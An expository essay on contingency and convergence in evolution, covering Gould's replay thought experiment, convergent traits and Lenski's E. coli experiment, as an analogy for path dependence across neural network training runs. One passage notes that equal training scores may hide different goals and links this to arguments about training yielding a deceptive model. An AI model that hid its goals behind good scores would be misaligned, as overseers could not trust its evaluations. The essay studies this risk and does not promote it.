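# Contingency and convergence in biological evolution as an analogy for neural network training

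## What would it mean for evolution or training to turn out the same way twice?

In evolutionary biology, an outcome is contingent if it depends on a history that could have gone differently. Convergence occurs when separate lineages independently arrive at a similar outcome, as dolphins, many fish and the extinct marine reptile *Ichthyosaurus* did when they evolved spindle-shaped bodies. Biologists have argued for decades over how much of the history of life is due to contingency and how much to convergence, and since 1988 they have also studied the question in the laboratory by letting several populations evolve side by side. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, similarly ask whether training the same neural network again would produce the same inner workings and the same goals.

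The biological debate took its present form from a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the seas of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed more than 500 million years old, and letting it run again. If each replay looked much like the original, the original outcome was more or less inevitable. Gould expected the replays to turn out differently, and he called the chance that anything like human intelligence would reappear "vanishingly small".

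Gould's evidence was the odd assortment of animals in the rock, of which only a few kinds left descendants. *Pikaia*, possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates, survived, while *Opabinia* and *Wiwaxia* died out. *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty, 2006) sets out two explanations. The survivors may have been much better adapted, in which case the same kinds would win on every replay. Or the extinction may have worked like a lottery among forms that were equally good in different ways, as Gould suggested. His best-known opponent, Simon Conway Morris, used much of the same evidence to argue that evolution does repeat itself. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, a study of gene expression in fishes, summarises his reasoning as being that life on earth has a limited set of niches and a limited number of engineering solutions to them.

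Taken literally, the thought experiment has a trivial answer. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers observes that, for a determinist, a world restarted from exactly the same state does exactly the same thing again, including producing human intelligence. One of the ways around this that he considers is to start the replays from states that differ too little for any observer to tell them apart. Laboratory biologists in effect do this when they make their populations as alike as they can and leave the rest to chance. Repeating a neural network's training run with identical random numbers, software and hardware can likewise produce exactly the same result. Such a repeat is not evidence that the outcome was robust, because testing robustness requires varying something.

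### Where the differences come from

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes evolution in terms of four processes. Mutation alters genetic sequences, and recombination shuffles existing variants. Genetic drift is the change in how common a variant is due to chance in which individuals survive and reproduce. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in ways that affect their survival and reproduction, and their offspring inherit those differences. Fitness is the reproductive success of a genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) in a given environment, and experimenters usually express it relative to an ancestor or competitor.

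Selection is the only one of the four that pushes systematically in one direction, and that is all Blount and colleagues mean by "determinism". Selection doesn't guarantee an outcome, because a beneficial mutation starts out in very few individuals and drift can eliminate it even from a large population. Beatty illustrates drift on its own with a simulation of populations of 100 individuals under no selection, in which the frequency of a gene starts at the same value and ends at two different ones.

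Biologists picture the combined effect of selection, mutation and drift using a fitness landscape, in which similar genotypes sit close together and the height at each point is that genotype's fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it. If the landscape is smooth and has one peak, every population eventually reaches it, but on a rugged landscape with many peaks, a population can get stuck on a lower one.

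Much of the ruggedness comes from epistasis, the dependence of one mutation's effect on which other mutations are present. In an invented example, the ancestor has a fitness of 1.00, mutation A alone raises it to 1.05, and mutation B alone raises it to 1.08. If the effects multiplied, an organism with both would have a fitness of about 1.13, and selection would favour that combination whichever mutation came first. If the two instead interfere and together give 0.95, the landscape has two peaks. Once A has spread through a population, losing A or adding B lowers fitness, so the population stays at 1.05 although it could have reached 1.08 from the start.

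Chance decided which mutation arrived first, but selection keeps the population where it is. Contingency is therefore not the same as luck, nor is it the opposite of selection. McConwell and Currie argue more generally in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that natural selection can itself be a source of contingency, since its results are sensitive to starting conditions.

### Two ideas under one word

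Gould never formally defined contingency, and Beatty found that he had conflated two ideas. The first is unpredictability, meaning that identical populations in identical environments may evolve differently. The second is causal dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on what came before, so different pasts lead to different outcomes. McConwell and Currie quote both ideas from a single page of *Wonderful Life*, where Gould wrote that altering an early event sends evolution down a radically different channel, and also that nobody could specify the outcome from the start. Readers still disagree about which he had in mind. Blount and colleagues think he leaned towards replaying evolution from an altered start, whereas a referee of McConwell and Currie's paper thought that replaying it from an identical start was closer to his position.

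"Unpredictability" is a slightly unfortunate label because it suggests a limit on what people know. The claim is about the process itself, in which the starting state and selection together don't fix the result. McConwell and Currie report that the philosopher Derek Turner prefers the term "causal insufficiency". Gould thought such outcomes could still be explained. A historian, for example, can explain why a war broke out without supposing that it had to.

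Beatty illustrates causal dependence by contrasting it with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its history doesn't help explain its position. Gould held that evolution does depend on its history, because ancestors limit the variations on which selection can act. Neither whales nor fish have legs, for fairly clear adaptive reasons, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have rudimentary pelvises that selection has not completely removed.

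An outcome can depend on the past and still be predictable. If two bowls sit side by side and a marble is released well inside one of them, it will predictably settle in that bowl, so where it ends depends on where it began. An unpredictable event can also make later outcomes depend on the past, as in the case of mutations A and B. Two identical populations acquire different mutations, which nobody could have predicted, and what each can evolve next depends on which mutation it has. Beatty describes a similar case in a footnote. He also offers a definition that combines the two ideas, under which a sequence of events is historically contingent if the earlier states were necessary (or nearly so) for the outcome but not sufficient for it.

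The philosopher Eric Desjardins went further and treated the two as aspects of one property. *Historicity in biology* (Cyr Desjardins, 2009) starts from the idea that historical processes retain information about their past, which they can do only if more than one outcome is possible and the outcome depends on what came before. In later work he calls this path dependence. Blount and colleagues summarize a path-dependent system as one with several possible paths from its initial state and several possible outcomes, where the path taken changes the probabilities of the outcomes. The marble in the single bowl is not path-dependent, because its many paths all lead to one place.

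Desjardins distinguishes path dependence from dependence on initial conditions alone. *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (Ereshefsky 2014) illustrates the difference with radiation exposure at Chernobyl. A man's probability of dying from the exposure depends largely on the dose he received, which is an initial condition. In a path-dependent process, later events and their order also matter.

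If Desjardins is right, Gould's two replays test different aspects of the same thing. The distinction is still useful because an experiment usually tests only one aspect at a time. To study unpredictability, a biologist starts several populations, called replicates, from one clone and treats them alike. To study causal dependence, the biologist has to take populations that already differ and place them under the same conditions.

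### From populations to training runs

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of adjustable numbers, its weights, of which a large language model has billions. The loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs miss their targets. For a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent is the usual way of reducing it. At each step the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

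new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

In practice the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the order of the data affects the route training takes. This order and the initial weights are both chosen at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) describes models from the Pythia family trained with nine different seeds, each giving different initial weights and a different ordering of the same data.

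Training runs can diverge because of changes much smaller than a new random seed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded rapidly as training went on. The finding does not establish whether the diverging runs end up different in any way that matters.

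In 2022 the alignment researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger defined path dependence in machine learning as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics. When path dependence is high, a small change in training can significantly change how the finished model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. When it is low, training tends to produce the same outcome despite such changes, and later stages may erase structures that formed early on, just as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts.

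Hebbar and Hubinger's definition of path dependence covers several properties, including variation between runs that differ only in their seed and the effect of small differences in set-up, such as those between two laboratories following broadly the same recipe. They suspected that these properties go together, but they had no proof and allowed that each might vary separately. They were also mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low in practice.

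Comparing networks trained with different seeds mixes Gould's two ideas, unpredictability and causal dependence, because the networks usually start from different weights and are also trained on the data in a different order. Replicate populations of bacteria descend from a single clone and differ only in what happens to them afterwards. Their closer counterpart is a set of training runs that share their initial weights and differ only in the order of the data.

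Alignment researchers care whether training turns out the same way twice because developers select models largely by how well they score. If models from different runs can score alike but differ internally, a good score does not show which goals a model has. Some arguments about whether training would produce a deceptive model depend on this point.

### The same at which level?

Whether two outcomes are "the same" depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. For example, *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reviews an experiment in which eight populations of yeast grew in a medium short of sulfate. After about 200 generations, the fitness of every population had risen by at least half. The experimenters then sequenced two clones from each population, and all sixteen carried changes in the same gene, *SUL1*, which encodes a protein that transports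 sulfate. Fifteen had extra copies of the gene, and the remaining one had several changes within the gene. But the number of copies ranged from two to sixteen, the duplicated stretch of DNA ran from 2.5 thousand to more than 40 thousand letters, and its ends fell in different places in each clone.

So evolution repeated itself in every population at the level of fitness and in every clone at the level of the gene, but not at the level of the exact mutation. Exact mutations can sometimes repeat too, since Orgogozo also lists seven insect species that evolved resistance to organophosphate insecticides through the same single change in the gene *ace-1*.

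Neural networks can be compared in similar ways. The pairs below match only in their level of detail, since a weight is not a kind of mutation and a network has no genes.

| In biology | In a neural network | What a comparison asks |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness in the environment where the population evolved | Loss on data like the training data | Do the replicates do equally well? |
| Traits | Behaviour on familiar inputs | Do they do it in the same outward way? |
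| Performance in other environments | Off-distribution behaviour | Do they still agree when conditions change? |
| Genes and molecular pathways | Mechanism, the computation inside the network | Do they rely on the same machinery? |
| Individual mutations | Weights | Are they the same in every detail? |

Two language models can have the same loss but behave differently, because loss is an average. One may do better on medical text and the other on poetry. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) therefore compare models' predictions directly. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models assign identical probabilities to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and grows as the probabilities move apart.

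Comparing weights can exaggerate the difference between two networks. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, reorders the weights but does not change what the network computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore measured the distance between networks both before and after rearranging the units to match as closely as possible. They also compared the networks' internal activity, which is closer to comparing their mechanisms, although networks with similar activity may still carry out different computations.

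Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory evolution studies and found that replicate populations often diverge more visibly as the comparison moves from fitness to the underlying traits and genes. Replicates that are equally fit in the environment where they evolved also often differ in other environments. This second finding is the closest biological parallel to the alignment researchers' worry, because a model's goals would matter most in situations its training did not cover, and equal losses on familiar data are only weak evidence that two models would behave alike there.

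## Does convergent evolution in nature show that outcomes were bound to occur?

Gould likened survival among the animals of the Burgess Shale to a lottery, because he thought no biologist who saw them alive could have picked out the survivors by specialisation, anatomical complexity, ecological prominence or any other trait that might plausibly have mattered. Orgogozo explains that the effects were lasting because the surviving body plans changed little afterwards. Gould saw the same pattern later in evolution. Land vertebrates descend from lobe-finned fishes, whose survival looked improbable, and mammals took over only because the dinosaurs (other than birds) died out.

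An outcome that nobody could have predicted may still have been inevitable. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, the philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) restate Gould's thesis without mentioning prediction. On their reading, an outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would be unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. The rise of the mammals would be contingent in this sense even if an observer in the Cretaceous had predicted the asteroid impact and its consequences.

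Palaeontologists have since found relatives for many of the animals that Gould thought so strange. *Hallucigenia*, for example, belongs near the velvet worms. Early animals may therefore have been less varied than he believed, which seems to weaken his argument that their survival was a lottery. Powell and Mariscal argue that this doesn't help his opponents either, because the view that the better-adapted animals survived also requires a wide range of animals to select from.

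Conway Morris made his name as a young man studying the same fossils, according to *Natural History*, and later became the leading champion of the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". In *Evolution* (2010), he called the process "remarkably predictable" because separate lineages have so often arrived at the same design.

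Resemblances between lineages do not by themselves show that outcomes were bound to occur. Lineages must also keep meeting the same problems, those problems must have few good solutions, and selection must be able to reach those solutions from wherever a lineage starts.

### What recurs and what does not

The most familiar example is the spindle-shaped body, which tapers at both ends and so moves through dense water with less drag. Ichthyosaurs descended from land reptiles and dolphins from land mammals, yet both came to look like sharks, whose ancestors never left the water. The palaeontologist George McGhee confidently predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would have the same shape.

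Gould would probably have agreed, at least about the outline. He accepted that physical laws set broad channels for the design of organisms and said that the question was "one of scale, or level of focus". He attributed the detail within those channels to contingency. Powell and Mariscal therefore argue that critics who show only that evolution repeats itself have refuted something he didn't claim. But they also fault him for dismissing the general constraints as uninteresting without saying why. He and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had once accused other biologists of much the same thing, admitting a rival explanation and then confining it to cases that didn't matter.

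Many cases of convergence go beyond a general outline. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* that C4 photosynthesis, a modified form that loses less water, has evolved independently at least 61 times. CAM, another water-saving form, has evolved at least 66 times. Orgogozo lists at least 49 animal lineages that evolved organs for detecting light, and thirteen Australian marsupials with placental counterparts elsewhere, including a wolf, an anteater and a flying squirrel.

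Sometimes whole communities converge. In 1998 the biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues treated the Caribbean islands as a natural experiment on *Anolis* lizards, with each isolated island serving as a replicate. On island after island, the lizards had separately evolved similar sets of forms, with each form specialised for a microhabitat such as tree trunks or thin twigs. Losos and colleagues took this as evidence against Gould's view, and so did Beatty.

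In other cases, lineages evolve different anatomy for the same task. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find grubs inside dead wood and dig them out. A woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls the grubs out with a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with chisel-like teeth and reaches in with a long, flexible finger. Blount and colleagues attribute the difference to ancestry, since birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks. The two animals have converged if we compare what they do, but not if we compare the anatomy they use.

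Blount and colleagues also mention adaptive types that have no counterpart, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus. They cite New Zealand as a reason to doubt that life on an Earth-like planet would resemble our own. Its climate and ecological opportunities were similar to those on the continents, but different animals evolved there. Bats were its only native land mammals, and its other animals included kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and giant insects. One of the bats spends part of its time on the ground.

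### Shared machinery

Powell and Mariscal object that many of the best-known convergences are not independent in the way the argument requires. Biologists usually call a trait convergent if the common ancestor of the two lineages lacked it. But both lineages may have inherited from that ancestor the developmental machinery (the genes and processes that build a body) from which they later evolved the trait. The trait's repeated evolution may then reflect this machinery at least as much as the environment. If the machinery could easily have been different, a replay of evolution from before it arose might never produce the trait.

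Gould expected lineages that inherited the same developmental pathways to evolve similar traits repeatedly. His example was the maxilliped, a feeding limb that crustaceans have repeatedly evolved from a front walking leg. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetitions" and reserve "true convergence" for other cases of repeated evolution, which are the only ones that count against Gould's view that evolutionary outcomes are contingent.

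The sticklebacks of glacial lakes show how separate events can share a cause. Many isolated populations of these fish have lost much of the bony armour around the pelvis. Orgogozo describes a survey of thirteen such populations, nine of which had independently lost DNA from the same short stretch. That stretch switches on a gene called *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis, so each deletion disabled a switch that all the fish had inherited. This is good evidence that sticklebacks would lose the armour again, but little evidence about animals built in other ways.

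The evidence from *Anolis* lizards has the same problem. The sea separates the islands, but the lizards that colonised them were built in very similar ways. Losos and colleagues therefore showed that similar lizards repeatedly evolve the same forms, but they could not show that a different sort of animal would have done so.

Shared genes don't always disqualify a case, as eyes show. Camera-type eyes, which have a single lens, occur in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods and jellyfish and their relatives, and even in some single-celled organisms. The gene *Pax-6* helps to trigger eye development in animals as distantly related as vertebrates and insects. Powell and Mariscal argue that this doesn't make all their eyes variations on one inherited design, because *Pax-6* starts the process without determining the features that make two eyes alike, such as the arrangement of lens and retina. Different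 lineages build those features by different pathways and even make their lenses from different proteins.

But the light-sensitive cell may have evolved only once. Powell and Mariscal conclude that complex eyes are a robust outcome if evolution starts with light-sensitive cells, and they leave open whether such cells would evolve again.

Besides independence, it matters how specific a rule is and whether it depends on something rare in the environment. The rule "organisms will find ways to regulate their temperature" is nearly bound to hold, but it is so vague that Gould could accept it. Flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, and mimicry of ants more than 70 times, but these outcomes depend on the existence of beetles and ants. The table applies Powell and Mariscal's reasoning to the main cases.

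| Repeated outcome | Developmental machinery | Weight against Gould |
|---|---|---|
| Image-forming eyes | Mostly different for the features that converge | Among the strongest cases, since the structures are also detailed |
| Drum-like ears in insects and vertebrates | Very different | Strong |
| Spindle-shaped body | Different, since squid have it too | Little, because the similarity is so general |
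| The fuller dolphin-like form | Vertebrate body plan in every case | Little |
| Marsupials and their placental counterparts | Mammalian body plan in every case | Little |
| *Anolis* forms | Very similar from the start | Little |
| Loss of pelvic armour in sticklebacks | The same gene in many populations | Little |

Failing the test does not by itself make a case evidence for Gould's view. Marsupials and placentals may have evolved similar forms because of mechanisms they inherited from a common ancestor, but selection might have produced similar animals without those mechanisms.

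The test is also hard to apply, because biologists must decide how much machinery two lineages have to share before it counts as the same. Evolutionary distance is a rough guide, but very distant relatives sometimes reactivate the same ancient genes. Scossa and colleagues point out that the same change in one protein affected the colouring of both beach mice and mammoths, whereas populations of a single species sometimes evolve the same trait through different genes. Powell and Mariscal admit that nobody can rule out hidden shared causes without life from another planet for comparison.

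### Convergence that depends on an earlier event

Squid resemble sharks in having spindle-shaped bodies and camera-type eyes, but the fuller resemblance, including the fins and the skeleton, appears only among vertebrates, whose backbone evolved once. Other large marine predators, such as octopuses and lobsters, did not converge on the shark shape. The shape is convergent among vertebrates, but it may be contingent on vertebrates having evolved.

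Trees follow the same pattern. Plants have evolved tall, long-lived woody trunks many times, so trees don't form a single family. But every tree is a vascular plant, with internal tissues that carry water and sugars, and vascular plants apparently arose only once, somewhat over 420 million years ago. The earliest vascular plants were not trees, but once vascular tissue existed, trees were likely to evolve wherever the environment suited them.

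Convergence of this kind is conditional. Asking whether trees are contingent or convergent makes little sense without asking what they are contingent on. Alignment researchers have also asked what dangerous traits in AI systems are contingent on. For trees, the answer depends on the definition. If tree ferns and dragon trees count, trees require vascular tissue. Under a stricter definition, a tree must have a trunk that thickens by adding rings of wood, and among living plants only seed plants have such trees. If any tall organism that lives on light counted, vascular tissue might not be necessary. Before there were trees, *Prototaxites*, long interpreted as a giant fungus, grew up to eight metres tall without vascular tissue.

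How repeatable evolution is therefore depends heavily on how far back the replay starts. Powell and Mariscal suggest that a range of mammalian forms may be highly repeatable over about 55 million years, given the mammalian body plan and the same recurring habitats. A replay from the Cambrian would first have to produce mammals. Gould and Conway Morris can both be right if evolution is repeatable within large groups but which groups come to exist is contingent.

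### Traits that evolved once

That reconciliation relies on the backbone and vascular tissue being contingent, and often the only evidence offered for this is that each evolved once. Whether a single origin is good evidence depends on what happened to any lineages that later began to evolve the same trait.

Suppose that a trait arises at random moments, on average 0.1 times per history if it is hard to evolve and five times if it is easy. We only ask whether a trait was bound to evolve if it did evolve, so we count only the histories in which it arises at least once. A hard trait arises exactly once in about 95% of these histories, and an easy trait in about 3%. On these assumptions, a single origin is strong evidence that the trait was hard to evolve.

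If the first lineage to acquire the trait spreads so fast that it leaves no room for a second, every history that contains the trait will contain exactly one origin, whether the trait was hard or easy to evolve. The number of origins is then no evidence of how hard it was. The first vascular plants could have shut out competitors in this way, since they could grow taller and colonise more of the land. Real cases presumably fall between these extremes, and later origins may also have died out without leaving fossils.

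Many independent origins are therefore better evidence of convergence than a single origin is of contingency, provided they pass Powell and Mariscal's test. To show that a unique trait was contingent, biologists need to know something about how it arose. The rise of the mammals is a stronger example of contingency than vascular tissue because it depended on an asteroid, which had nothing to do with how well mammals were adapted. Plants took a very long time to grow tall, which could mean that the first steps were difficult or that suitable conditions came late.

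According to Orgogozo, one unsolved problem in predicting evolution is how to estimate the probability of complex events that happened only once. One such event is the merger of cells that produced mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy. She thinks reproducing this merger in the laboratory might take thousands or millions of years.

### Why counting cases is not enough

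A list of convergences doesn't show how often lineages in similar conditions evolve the same trait. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores and once each in two other groups of mammals, the creodonts and the South American marsupials. To know how repeatable this is, biologists would have to know how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never evolved sabre teeth. Blount and colleagues observe that this number is rarely available. Biologists have only lists of cases where convergence occurred and cases where it did not.

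It is also uncertain whether species with similar traits evolved in similar environments. Orgogozo notes that biologists tend to pick out the similar traits first and then look for a shared environment to explain them. Many animals in snowy places are white, presumably for camouflage, but the snow flea, a tiny springtail, is dark and stands out. Perhaps it has no predators to hide from and needs to absorb heat from the sun. If so, it faced different selection pressures from the white animals, and its dark color isn't a failure to converge.

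Stayton (2015), in *What does convergent evolution mean?*, adds that biologists define and measure convergence inconsistently, which weakens the conclusions they draw from how common it is.

Even a reliable rate would not settle the dispute with Gould, because his claim was about how often an outcome appears across whole histories of life. An outcome can be unlikely in any one lineage and still be nearly certain to occur somewhere. Suppose a lineage with simple eyespots has a 5% chance of evolving a lens. If 100 such lineages evolve independently, at least one will evolve a lens in more than 99% of histories. Roughly 70 lineages have eyespots that never developed into eyes with lenses, and Powell and Mariscal use similar reasoning to explain why this does not show that such eyes are contingent.

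Recent comparative work has tried to explain why some pairs of lineages converge more than others. Blount and colleagues found that, with some exceptions, close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones. They expected this because close relatives share genes and developmental processes and tend to live in similar ways.

*Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (Tobler, Greenway and Kelley, 2026) separated these two explanations using fish that live in springs full of hydrogen sulfide, which kills most animals at tiny concentrations. The study compared ten lineages that independently colonised such springs in Florida, Mexico and the Dominican Republic with ten related lineages from ordinary water nearby. The fish all belong to one family, but their lineages span 40 million years of divergence.

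The data covered the activity of 11,390 genes in the gills of 118 fish. For each of the 45 pairs of spring lineages, Tobler and colleagues counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both lineages relative to the fish from ordinary water. The counts ranged from 0 to 412. Genes known to help detoxify sulfide were among those that shifted most consistently, and some genes were counted in as many as 38 of the 45 pairs.

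They then tested whether the number of shared shifts depended on how closely related the two lineages were or on how similar their springs were in temperature, chemistry and climate. Pairs from more similar springs shared more shifts. The estimated effect of environmental difference, on a standardised scale, was −0.34 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.17). There was no sign that closer relatives converged more, with an estimate for evolutionary distance of 0.13 (−0.22 to 0.44). Relatedness and habitat were almost uncorrelated in this sample, so their effects could be separated.

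The finding weakens a common argument for contingency. At least some of the differences between the fish followed differences between the springs. Biologists who classed all seven habitats simply as "sulfide springs" might have attributed the differences between the fish to chance. But ten lineages are a small sample, and the zeros came from pairing the only Dominican species with several others. The result is also a correlation, and the fish may have adjusted their gene activity during their lives without evolving, although experiments on one of the species suggest this plays only a minor part.

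How closely these fish were related may have made no difference because they all started with the same relevant biochemistry. Sulfide disrupts a way of producing energy that animals inherited from very distant ancestors, and the pathway for removing sulfide is just as old. Tobler and colleagues suggest that the fish only had to modify these ancient systems. By Powell and Mariscal's standard, the study does not test whether life with a different biochemistry would have evolved the same solution.

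Three of the species live in the same spring and share many shifts in gene activity, but an earlier comparison of their genomes found little convergence. Tobler and colleagues also lack reliable dates for when most of the lineages entered the springs, so some may have had longer to adapt than others. Laboratory biologists avoid this problem by choosing the ancestor, the environment and when the experiment starts.

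## How alike are the twelve E. coli populations in Lenski's experiment?

The biologist Richard Lenski started the longest-running experiment of this kind in 1988, at the University of California, Irvine. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain, and he and his colleagues have kept them under the same conditions ever since. The experiment therefore tests for contingency in the sense of unpredictability.

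In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski recalls that he originally planned to run the experiment for 2,000 generations. An earlier and almost identical experiment of his had lasted 400 generations, and he suspected that only one or two mutations had spread through each population in that time. He wanted the new populations to explore the fitness landscape more widely. He used twelve populations because the machine that swirled the flasks could hold only twelve, according to *The Forever Experiment*, an essay by a colleague who had argued for 30 to 50.

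The experiment later moved to Michigan State University and is now at the University of Texas at Austin. *Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, and Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Barrick, Blount and colleagues, 2023) gives the count as more than 77,000 generations, and the colleague's essay gives it as above 80,000. At about 2,400 generations a year, the populations should have reached roughly 84,000 by October 2026 if nothing has interrupted them since. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment at 73,500 generations, when the researchers froze the populations.

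### How the experiment works

Every day, a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The bacteria grow until they have used up the glucose, then stop growing until the next transfer. Only one cell in a hundred is transferred, so the population has to grow 100-fold to recover its size, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. By the end of the day, each flask holds about 500 million cells.

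Lenski chose a low concentration of glucose to keep the ecology simple. Dense cultures build up by-products, and a strain that can feed on them may do best while it is rare. Two strains can then coexist, because each gains ground when the other becomes common. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. It makes fitness hard to measure, because a strain's advantage depends on how common it is. The medium also contains citrate. The ancestor could not use it as food, and only one of the populations has evolved to grow on it.

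The water is the only ingredient that nobody controls exactly, since it always contains traces of impurities. Lenski doubts that this has mattered much. If the bacteria had adapted to different water in different years, their measured fitness would have risen and fallen erratically, but it has risen fairly smoothly.

Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The bacteria revive when they thaw, so evolved populations can compete directly with their own ancestor. To measure fitness, a researcher mixes the two in equal amounts and lets them grow together in the usual medium. They carry different versions of a genetic marker that has no effect on fitness there but makes their colonies red or white on a special plate. Counting the colonies before and after shows how much each competitor grew, and fitness is the ratio of their growth rates:

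relative fitness = ln(final ÷ initial number of evolved cells) / ln(final ÷ initial number of ancestral cells)

If the evolved cells double 7.5 times in a day and the ancestral cells double 5 times, the evolved population has a fitness of 7.5/5 = 1.5. A mixture that starts the day with equal numbers of both ends it with almost six evolved cells for every ancestral one.

According to *The stagnation paradox*, people often misread a fitness of 1.5 to mean that the evolved bacteria would grow 50% faster in a flask of their own. Grown separately, the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor, although the cells are larger.

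### Nearly the same fitness curve

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, measured fitness at 41 points over the first 50,000 generations. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes the procedure as a single day's competition against the ancestor, which the researchers repeated for samples 500 to 2,000 generations apart. Improvement slowed over time, and they compared two formulas for average fitness *w* after *t* generations:

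hyperbolic curve: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

power law: w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.0950

The hyperbolic curve levels off at about 1.70, whereas the power law never stops rising. Under the power law, average fitness reaches about 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.70 after 50,000, so the bacteria gained more in the first 10,000 generations than in the next 40,000. The power law fitted the measurements better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbolic curve predicted too little improvement.

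Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested the two curves on a further 10,000 generations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples of nine populations from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. By then the ancestor was too weak an opponent for precise measurement, so they used a strain from one of the evolved populations. All nine populations were still improving. Their fitness rose by an average of 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the power law predicted 3.9% and the hyperbolic curve 1.3%. The average course of fitness was therefore fairly predictable from early data, although the specific mutations behind it were not.

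The populations differed slightly in fitness. The table shows the standard deviation between them as a percentage of the opponent's fitness, after allowing for measurement error.

| Populations compared | Generation 40,000 | Generation 50,000 | Generation 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 4.42% | 4.48% | 5.11% |
| Without the three mutators | 2.95% | 2.63% | 3.82% |
| Without the mutators and Ara+1 | 1.85% | 1.45% | 1.35% |

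The differences in fitness among the populations are small compared with their average gain of about 70% over the ancestor. But they are too consistent to be measurement error, even among the five most ordinary populations, and they have persisted for tens of thousands of generations.

The table probably understates how much the twelve populations differ, because the three it omits are unusual. One is the population that grows on citrate, which makes the standard competition unsuitable. The other two no longer form colonies that researchers can reliably count.

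### Mutators and a laggard

Much of the spread in fitness comes from the mutators, populations in which a defect in DNA repair has greatly increased the mutation rate. In the three mutators that Lenski and colleagues tested (Ara−1, Ara−4 and Ara+3), single-letter changes in the DNA had become about 100 times as frequent. These were the three fittest populations at all three time points. Theory predicts this as long as useful mutations remain available, because they arise sooner in mutators, although mutators also acquire more harmful ones.

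According to *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N’Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), half of the twelve populations have become mutators. Three of these six must be Ara−2, Ara−3 and Ara+6, which are missing from the table. The repair defects that made them mutators probably spread because they arose in cells that also carried highly beneficial mutations, not because they were useful in themselves. These bacteria never exchange genes, so the two spread together. This is a large difference between populations that started the same, and it affected how fast they evolved afterwards.

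Ara+1 is unusual in the opposite direction. At every time point its fitness was at least 4% below that of any other population in the comparison. It also improved the least between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, gaining 2.5% while the others gained 3.7% to 7.6%. Beneficial mutations in this experiment tend to help less when the bacteria carrying them are already fit, so a less fit population ought to catch up. Lenski and colleagues infer that Ara+1 has moved into a part of the fitness landscape with fewer or smaller opportunities to improve.

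Lenski and colleagues conjecture that the cause is a mobile piece of DNA called IS*150*, which has copied itself into an unusually large number of places in the genome of Ara+1. An insertion usually disrupts a gene more severely than a single-letter change does, which may leave less room for fine adjustment later. If this explanation is right, Ara+1 is a real example of early mutations limiting what selection can achieve later, although the population is still improving and so has not reached a fitness peak.

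### The same genes, but rarely the same mutations

When the experiment began, nobody had sequenced a bacterial genome, so researchers could estimate the number of beneficial mutations only from jumps in fitness. Their first estimate was about 3.7 per population in 2,000 generations. Sequencing later showed an average of about 7.5 mutations of all kinds over the same period, many of them clearly beneficial.

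*Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon et al., 2016) reports on 264 genomes from the twelve populations. In the populations that kept a low mutation rate, about half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 57 genes, which make up only about 2% of the protein-coding DNA. The same few genes therefore acquired mutations far more often than they would if mutations were spread evenly. Mutators, the populations that evolved a high mutation rate, are less useful for this comparison because they accumulate so many mutations that don't affect fitness.

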